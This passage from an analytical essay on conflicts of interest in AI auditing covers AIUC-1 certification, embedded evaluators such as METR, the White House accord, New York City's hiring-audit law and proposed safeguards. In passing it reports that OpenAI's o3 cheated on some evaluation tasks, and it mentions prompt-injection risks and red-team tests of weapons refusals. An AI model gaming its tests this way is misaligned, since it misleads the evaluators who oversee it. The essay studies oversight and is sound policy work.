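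ISAE 3000 covers how to run an audit but not what a good recommendation algorithm should do. According to Brown, the criteria for judging technical behaviour were largely missing, so each audit firm worked from the law and developed its own test of what was sufficient. Such a firm both sets the pass mark and decides whether the platform paying it has reached that mark. No committee votes on the criteria, and rival auditors and users have no chance to object before the firm applies them.

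The Act limits other conflicts. An auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the previous year, must promise not to sell any for a year afterwards, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. An auditor could obey these rules and still choose criteria its client can easily meet. Brown proposes developing shared criteria for AI, which would move the conflict of interest in writing standards from individual audits to whoever drafts the shared criteria.

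### AIUC-1

Private schemes already offer shared criteria. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. These are programs that can take actions such as answering customers or issuing refunds. AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements, which cover risks such as hidden instructions that trick an agent into misbehaving. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser explains how the scheme divides the work. Schellman, the scheme's first accredited auditor, describes the steps before the tests.

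| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writes the standard | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Approves the auditors | AIUC |
| Finds gaps before the assessment and helps to fix them | AIUC |
| Runs the technical tests, then repeats them every quarter | AIUC |
| Collects evidence and writes the audit report | An approved auditor that the vendor chooses |
| Issues the certificate | AIUC |
| Sells insurance for certified agents | AIUC |

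All four conflicts are present. AIUC profits if buyers come to demand its standard, and it tests agents that its own staff helped prepare. Vendors can choose among competing auditors, and the body that approves those auditors needs them to bring in clients.

The self-review is the most surprising conflict, because AIUC apparently doesn't let its auditors do the same thing. A supplier's listing on AWS Marketplace mentions an impartiality rule that stops AIUC-1 auditors from helping clients prepare. Yet Schellman describes a process, also published by the Cloud Security Alliance, in which AIUC's own team helps the client update its policies and technical safeguards, then attacks the agent to test them. A successful attack is harder to explain away than a badly written policy, and a separate auditor still reviews the evidence, but AIUC would have to report that its own advice had failed.

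AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If AIUC certifies a dangerous agent and then insures it, AIUC loses money when the agent causes harm. UL's early testing for fire insurers and Hartford's boiler inspections are precedents.

How well the incentive works depends on who pays the claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that passing a doubtful agent earns AIUC an extra $60,000 and adds a 5% chance of a $2 million claim. The expected loss is $100,000, so AIUC would do better to refuse. If other insurers agree to pay 80% of the claim, AIUC's expected loss falls to $20,000, and passing the agent becomes profitable. The incentive also disappears if a vendor buys the certificate without the policy, and it never protects people whose losses the policy excludes.

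Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings that borrowers pay for, and cites the security writer Zack Korman's argument that AIUC has a conflict at every step. Neither gives an example of an agent that AIUC passed but should have failed. Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 does not define an "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product and uses the certificate covers. Common Criteria certificates misled buyers in the same way when vendors chose a narrow scope.

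AIUC's investors may create another conflict of interest. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from a group that included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB. LRQA, which joined a pilot of AIUC-1, reports that AIUC used feedback from more than 100 people responsible for risk at large companies, including security chiefs from Google Cloud and MongoDB. Some of the investors may therefore have commented on the standard. Mann's main business interest is in Anthropic, whose models power many AI agents, so a lenient AIUC-1 could help Anthropic's customers sell their agents. But widespread failures of those agents would hurt Anthropic too, and there is no evidence that Mann has influenced a requirement or a test.

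The scheme had one accredited auditor in February 2026, according to the AWS listing. Sensiba later announced its own provisional accreditation and named five others, including Schellman, BDO, Grant Thornton and Coalfire. Having more auditors gives a vendor more opportunity to look for a lenient one, although AIUC's control of the technical tests limits what a lenient auditor can do.

In October the AICPA, an accountants' association, formed a partnership with AIUC to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The review combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Each partner writes a standard, and AIUC and the AICPA's members earn money from assessing companies against these standards.

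### Evaluators inside AI companies

METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI models can carry out long or dangerous tasks on their own, has influenced the policies of companies it evaluates. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer promises to add safeguards, or to stop, if its models reach certain levels of danger. Anthropic published one that month and thanked ARC Evals for its help. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies.

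METR stands to gain influence more than income from helping to write standards. A policy that calls for outside tests of what models can do on their own creates demand for METR's speciality. METR has said that it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. It also faces a mild self-review conflict, because a finding that these policies work badly would reflect badly on an idea it helped to spread. But its early role may also make it better at noticing when a company weakens its promises.

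METR's need for access to unreleased models is a more serious source of dependence. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication. Readers therefore knew about the condition, though they could not know what METR would have written without it.

Two developers announced terms in late 2026 that give evaluators more freedom. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said that six METR staff would have access much like its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

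OpenAI named four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information but can only ask for a delay in publication. An assessor that hopes to be invited back may find that request hard to refuse, and a delay could hold back a warning until after a model's release.

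Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is generous, because government examiners have a legal right to enter a bank, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. Some evidence suggests that a critical report need not end an evaluator's access. In April 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated on a small share of its tasks, and OpenAI still let METR evaluate GPT-5 later that year. One case can't show how other developers would react, or what evaluators leave out of their reports.

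Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025 and so owns part of it. That might make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI, or make OpenAI reluctant to show it sensitive material. The stake was small and there is no sign that it has affected Goodfire's work, but readers of a Goodfire report on OpenAI should know about it.

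### Auditors under the White House accord

Six companies will soon need an outside auditor, whatever that turns out to mean. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. It gave no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

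- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish anything.

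The White House has not announced who is drafting the standards. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it referred to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, an auditor would be checking the company that pays it against that company's own rules. PCI DSS, by contrast, comes from the card brands, which can refuse a merchant's report.

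The order of the deadlines could create another conflict. Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before its standards must be ready, so it could easily ask the auditor to comment on them. The auditor would then assess the company against standards it had helped shape. No company has announced such a plan, and an auditor's comments might well improve a hurried draft, but the published deadlines come with no rule against the practice.

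The auditor's job is also unclear. The White House said the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to the Jerusalem Post. That could mean monitoring a model every day or judging once a year whether the company's monitoring works, and a firm that did both would be assessing its own work.

Some firms that could do this work are already trying to influence its rules. Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and outside checks on the assessors' quality, with accreditation where appropriate. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary linked to the assessor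 A-LIGN, also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly.

These proposals are reasonable, but they would also help the firms making them. Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance, so it could easily meet an accreditation requirement that might keep out newer rivals. Desai admits that technical evaluators understand how models behave while assurance professionals know how to check controls, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Whoever defines "external auditor" will therefore decide how the work is split between firms like Schellman and organisations like METR.

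### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest experience with a law that requires independent audits of AI. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

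The city's rules define independence mainly by past work and financial ties. They permanently bar anyone who has helped use, develop or distribute a tool from auditing it, whereas FedRAMP's and CMMC's bans have time limits. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The rules still let employers and vendors choose and pay the auditor, and the auditor can start selling the vendor other services once the audit ends.

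The city wrote the test itself. Auditors compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so there is no pass-or-fail decision in which an auditor could be lenient. Auditors can still influence the result by deciding which data to accept.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its software falls outside the legal definition and publish nothing. An employer that dislikes its audit results has a reason to decide this, since publishing them might invite a discrimination claim.

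Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors, for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Because the law was vague, auditors, vendors and employers had to work out in practice what it required.

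The narrowed definition is the best evidence of capture in AI assurance so far. The rules shifted and an industry had pushed for the shift, which are two of the things Carpenter and Moss ask for. The interviews are weaker evidence of how the city would have written the definition without the lobbying. The companies that gained were mainly employers and vendors, and the narrower definition presumably reduced auditors' business.

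The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer has used. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about such tools also never reached the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

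## Which safeguards could carry over to AI assurance

Security certification and financial auditing use several safeguards against conflicts of interest. One is the back-check, and the New York comptroller's second look at the same companies was a kind of back-check. Most of these safeguards depend on a good supply of assessors, clients and accepted tests, and AI assurance is short of all three.

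### How AI assurance differs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of the most capable AI systems. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20.

Clients are even scarcer. An assessor with only two might go out of business if it lost one. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is a common warning sign. An AI assessor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord, all paying equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. It could get below the limit by taking on other work, but consulting work would create a new conflict.

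The tests are also immature. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with the client to define what counts as good. A system can also give different answers to the same question, and an update can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

Finally, as METR's position shows, assessors depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

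### Who sets the pass mark

Taking standard-writing away from paid assessors would address the conflict of interest it creates. The argument for doing this in AI rests mostly on logic, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act left researchers no good way to test it.

Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a version of this separation. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets the safety outcomes and licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), test whether AI systems achieve them. A draft federal bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, license the IVOs and set the outcomes. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI set only the audit method. Fathom prefers outcomes because they define what "safe enough" means. The Digital Services Act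 audits support Fathom's argument, since their rules set only a method.

The states have gone less far. Virginia ordered a study, and Fathom reports that Connecticut passed a voluntary pilot in which the state sets the standards. California's SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, is also voluntary. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says that working groups will gather stakeholders' views on which safety standards to use, so assessors may well influence the choice. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names Fathom as the bill's sponsor. Fathom spent two years developing the model and gains influence whenever a state adopts it, so its report of growing agreement is partly advocacy.

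Illinois has a different way of keeping assessors from writing the standard. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), each large developer writes its own safety framework. From 2028, it must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with that framework and with the Act's other safety and disclosure requirements. The company being assessed therefore writes much of the standard, as the lock makers did. It must explain how it takes account of national and international standards, but this will limit its freedom only when detailed standards exist.

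Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and criteria, so that a developer can't limit them to tests it expects to pass. This protects auditors from the developer's influence but gives them back the power to set the pass mark. A public body could avoid both problems by setting the pass mark and leaving the method to the auditor. For instance, it might require that no more than 1% of attempts to get weapons instructions from a model succeed, without specifying how the auditor should make those attempts.

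Disclosure and recusal are milder remedies for assessors who help draft standards. In December 2025, METR, Transluce and other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. AEF-1 is also an example of evaluators writing rules for evaluators, although its rules restrict them.

Disclosure does more to inform readers than to change how assessors behave. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, lists authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, UL Solutions and AIUC, all of which could gain if developers bought more assessments. Readers can see those affiliations but can't tell who argued for which recommendation, and most of the authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. Recusal goes further, but as on any standards committee, it works only for narrow decisions, such as whether to adopt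 METR's own test.

### Advice, shares and job changes

Banning assessors from advising a client and then assessing it would prevent them from reviewing their own work. Studies of financial auditors found only mixed evidence that consulting made them lenient, but a ban causes little difficulty where clients can easily find another firm, which AI developers often can't. Assessment is also hard to separate from advice when the assessor has to help the client decide what to test.

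The Illinois General Assembly passed an Act that bans some financial ties between AI developers and their auditors but does not ban auditors from advising developers. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Anthropic could not hire Goodfire as its auditor because Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, but OpenAI could. A firm could apparently help write a developer's framework and audit it a few months later. The Act does require "generally accepted auditing standards", which might include accountants' rules against reviewing their own work, but it does not specify which standards apply.

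California also passed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, the bill stops auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and bars audits where a financial or business tie could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, testified in favour of the bill. A register could help clients find competent firms, but also help established firms like BABL AI keep out competitors.

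Share ownership is a bigger problem in AI than in most fields, because many of the experts used to work for developers and still own shares in them. If the developer is private, these experts may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, they would let a recent employee of the developer work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. They admit that the lead auditor could then lead in name only, while the subcontractor does all the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings, as Illinois does, should discourage this.

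### Who chooses the assessor and who pays

Of these safeguards, taking the choice and payment of assessors away from clients has the best evidence. Researchers did this in Gujarat, alongside back-checks.

A common fund would be easier to set up for AI developers, who are few and rich, than for thousands of small merchants. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. Auditing all six companies in the White House accord would then cost at least $6 million a year. The Illinois audit requirement begins at $500 million in revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of running its Act. It could collect audit fees in the same way, but the legislature chose to let each developer hire its own auditor.

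*Frontier AI Auditing* makes the rules on independence stricter as an audit promises more. It describes four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 takes weeks, relies heavily on what the company says, and needs only standard disclosure of conflicts.
- Level 2 takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence. It adds cooling-off periods, published contract terms and a requirement that auditors have several sources of income.
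- Level 3 lasts for years and covers all of the company's activities. Someone other than the developer must pay, and an oversight body sees the full report.
- Level 4 is meant to catch even a determined attempt to deceive the auditors, and uses several independently selected teams.

The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. Both levels allow the developer to pay the auditor. This seems backwards, because a short audit that takes the company's word for most things gives an auditor more room to be lenient. The paper recommends the lower levels for a practical reason: levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026. But a common fund needs no new technology, and a level 1 audit could use one too. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular way of paying, though they wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

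Random assignment of assessors would be harder to carry over than pooled payment. If only three organisations can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and one of them has advised the developer, only two are left to choose from. The assessor would also need a legal right of access, because a developer that did not choose its assessor has less reason to cooperate.

IVOs would not necessarily solve this problem. Fathom favours a competitive market for IVOs, but if developers can choose among licensed ones, the most lenient could win the most work. Anderson and Murdoch had the same fear about Common Criteria laboratories. Fathom partly concedes the point, saying that competition suits voluntary schemes better than mandatory ones. It also says that Anthropic has called for pooled funding and for safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI would let developers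 hire their own auditors.

### Back-checks and accreditation

Back-checks can expose leniency whatever its cause, and the evidence for them from Gujarat and from inspections of financial auditors is fairly strong. Some governments already have the staff to do them. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, probably more than METR and Apollo Research combined.

A back-checker would need a saved copy of the exact model that the auditor tested, with the same safeguards and settings. It would also need to make enough attempts to tell a real difference from chance. If the auditor got 3 harmful answers in 100 attempts and the back-checker got 6, the difference could easily be due to chance. That would be much less likely if they got 30 and 60 in 1,000 attempts each.

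Illinois has made back-checks difficult. No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep a copy (DLA Piper, 2026). The Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* asks professional associations to consider contract terms that would let an overseer see information about their members' clients, which could avoid this gap. It also recommends public registers of assessors and the publication of disciplinary decisions. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded the Partnership, so some of its backers are likely clients of the assessors it wants to regulate. However, these proposals would make it harder for assessors to be lenient.

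The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered accrediting assurance firms, certifying their methods, and certifying or registering individual professionals. The government chose to start with the professionals because the market and its technical standards were too young for the other two. That order is sensible, since an accreditation body needs standards to accredit against, but a personal code of ethics cannot change how an assessor's employer earns its money.

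The people preparing the British code have interests too. BCS, a professional body for IT workers, chairs the group and had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, which might bring it members or income. The trade association techUK leads the industry advisory group and says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that it will represent "the companies building, buying and deploying AI". Companies that may need assessments are therefore helping to write the assessors' code. The government hopes the assurance market will grow from about £1 billion to £18.8 billion by 2035, which could make the government reluctant to exclude weak firms.

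### Private warnings and publication

FedRAMP's confidential channel may have made it easier for assessors to leave problems out of their reports. An AI scheme would do better to require assessors to report serious problems. Under the federal draft bill, an IVO would have to notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat. The IVO would still decide what counted as imminent, but it could tell its client that the law required the report.

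The Illinois Act contains no such duty and no special channel for auditors. Anyone may report a critical safety incident, but an auditor who was merely denied information has no incident to report. The developer may also impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. California's AB 1405 addresses a different obstacle by barring an audit firm from punishing its own employees for certain disclosures.

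Publication rights reduce the developer's power over what outsiders learn. The evidence for them is mostly indirect. For example, the name of the laboratory that passed Britain's card terminals was kept secret. In Illinois, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and the developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as confidentiality allows.

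Some secrecy is necessary, because a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may contain dangerous information. But if only the developer and its auditor see the full report, nobody else can tell whether a redaction protects the public or hides a failure. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor certify that the published summary is fair, and that an arbitrator or standards body settle disputes over redactions. METR has already read the full version of one safety document and commented on whether its redactions were reasonable.

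### Liability

Assessors have more to lose from leniency if they might have to pay for careless work. The evidence from security is poor because the lawsuits against Trustwave revealed so little. In AI, the damage could also far exceed the assessor's fee. Illinois's definition of a catastrophic risk includes damage of more than $1 billion, over a thousand times the price of a $1 million audit. Few assessors could pay even a small part of that, so the threat of a larger bill would add little, and it might drive careful assessors away from the most dangerous systems.

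Illinois fines developers up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, but its Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, provided that the auditor or the developer is still responsible. The Partnership on AI would require assessors to carry insurance once insurers offer suitable policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that governments require developers that sell to them to carry AI insurance. Two of its authors work for AIUC, which sells such insurance.

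### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Conflict it addresses | Evidence that it works | What helps in AI | What hinders in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating rule-writing from paid assessment | Standard-writing interest | Weak: no comparison group | Few standards are settled yet | Assessors hold much of the expertise |
| Disclosure and recusal for drafters | Standard-writing interest | Weak: disclosure doesn't remove bias | Evaluators have already accepted some disclosure | Most experts have ties to declare |
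| Bans on advice | Self-review | Mixed | Few firms depend on selling both yet | Clients have few other firms to ask |
| Pooled payment and assignment | Client-pays model | Strong in Gujarat, as part of a package | Few, rich developers could share the cost | Few assessors to draw from |
| Public back-checks | Leniency from any conflict | Fairly strong | Some governments have skilled staff | Models change, and developers control access |
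| Confidential reporting | Fear of losing a client or access | Weak, with a risk of softer reports | A legal duty could replace private favours | Confidentiality agreements |
| Publication rights | Developer's control over findings | Indirect | Some developers already allow independent reports | Some findings are dangerous to publish |
| Liability | Gain from leniency | Weak: few cases reach judgment | Could be tied to shared good practice | Losses may far exceed an assessor's means |

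### Would separation shut out the experts?

The most serious objection is that strictly separating assessors from standards writers would exclude the only people able to write usable tests. People learn what a test of an AI model measures by running it, watching the model find an unintended shortcut, and fixing the test. A committee that had never done this might write a test that every model passes, or one that fails safe models. The resulting standard would be impartial but wouldn't protect the public. Vendors made a similar complaint about the NSA's evaluators.

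This objection is strong for narrow subjects such as biological weapons, but too broad for AI as a whole, since governments already employ some of the experts. University researchers can also write criteria. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed interview questions, a rubric and a report template. They tried these materials on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six practitioners. The results were encouraging but preliminary, and neither system posed risks like those of a frontier model.

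Supporters of separation have three main replies:

- Recusal can be temporary. An assessor's employee could help draft a test and then stay off audits that use it for a year. If the field has 300 people, a committee of ten would remove about 3% of them. But if only eight people understand a subject, losing three for a year would hurt.
- Governments can pay the drafters. This removes the need to rely on volunteers whose employers hope to sell the test, although a drafter who plans to return to an assessor still has a reason to please it.
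- More people can learn to do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. The UK is preparing a list of the skills that assessors need.

Public funding is probably the best short-term safeguard, because governments can hire people to draft standards sooner than they can train a profession of auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that Illinois had left roughly a year and a half to build auditing expertise, and about a year of that remains. Experts with a stake in the outcome can still advise on the test, as long as someone else sets the pass mark.

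### One audit from start to finish

In this invented example, a public agency wants to know whether a developer's chatbot helps people make nerve agents. The audit uses every safeguard.

1. The agency pays a group of chemists and AI researchers to draft the criterion. One works for an assessor. She explains how people get round a model's refusals, but leaves the room when the others decide the pass mark. They choose a limit of 1% of attempts, publish the draft and answer comments. She stays off audits that use the criterion for a year.
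2. The agency has three accredited assessors. One advised the developer last year, so the agency excludes it and draws one of the other two at random. It pays $1.2 million from a fund to which all large developers contribute.
3. The developer must give the assessor the model that customers will use and save an exact copy. The assessor makes 1,000 attempts and gets usable instructions in 22 of them, or 2.2%, which is too far above the limit to blame on chance.
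4. The developer refuses to hand over its logs of similar attempts by customers. The assessor must record this as a finding and tell the agency at once, so it can't mention the refusal privately and leave it out of the report.
5. Agency staff choose some of the tests without telling the assessor which, and make 200 attempts on the saved copy. Five succeed, or 2.5%, which agrees well with the assessor's result. If none had succeeded, the agency would have investigated the assessor, because strictness can be careless too.
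6. The developer may correct factual errors, and the report includes its objections. The assessor then publishes the result, the pass mark and the refusal to share logs. It removes the wording of the successful attempts, and an arbitrator decides whether anything else should stay secret.
7. The developer cannot sue over an honest finding, but the assessor would be liable if it had invented results or skipped tests it claimed to have run. When the developer changes the model's safeguards, the finding no longer applies to the new version, and the agency orders another test.
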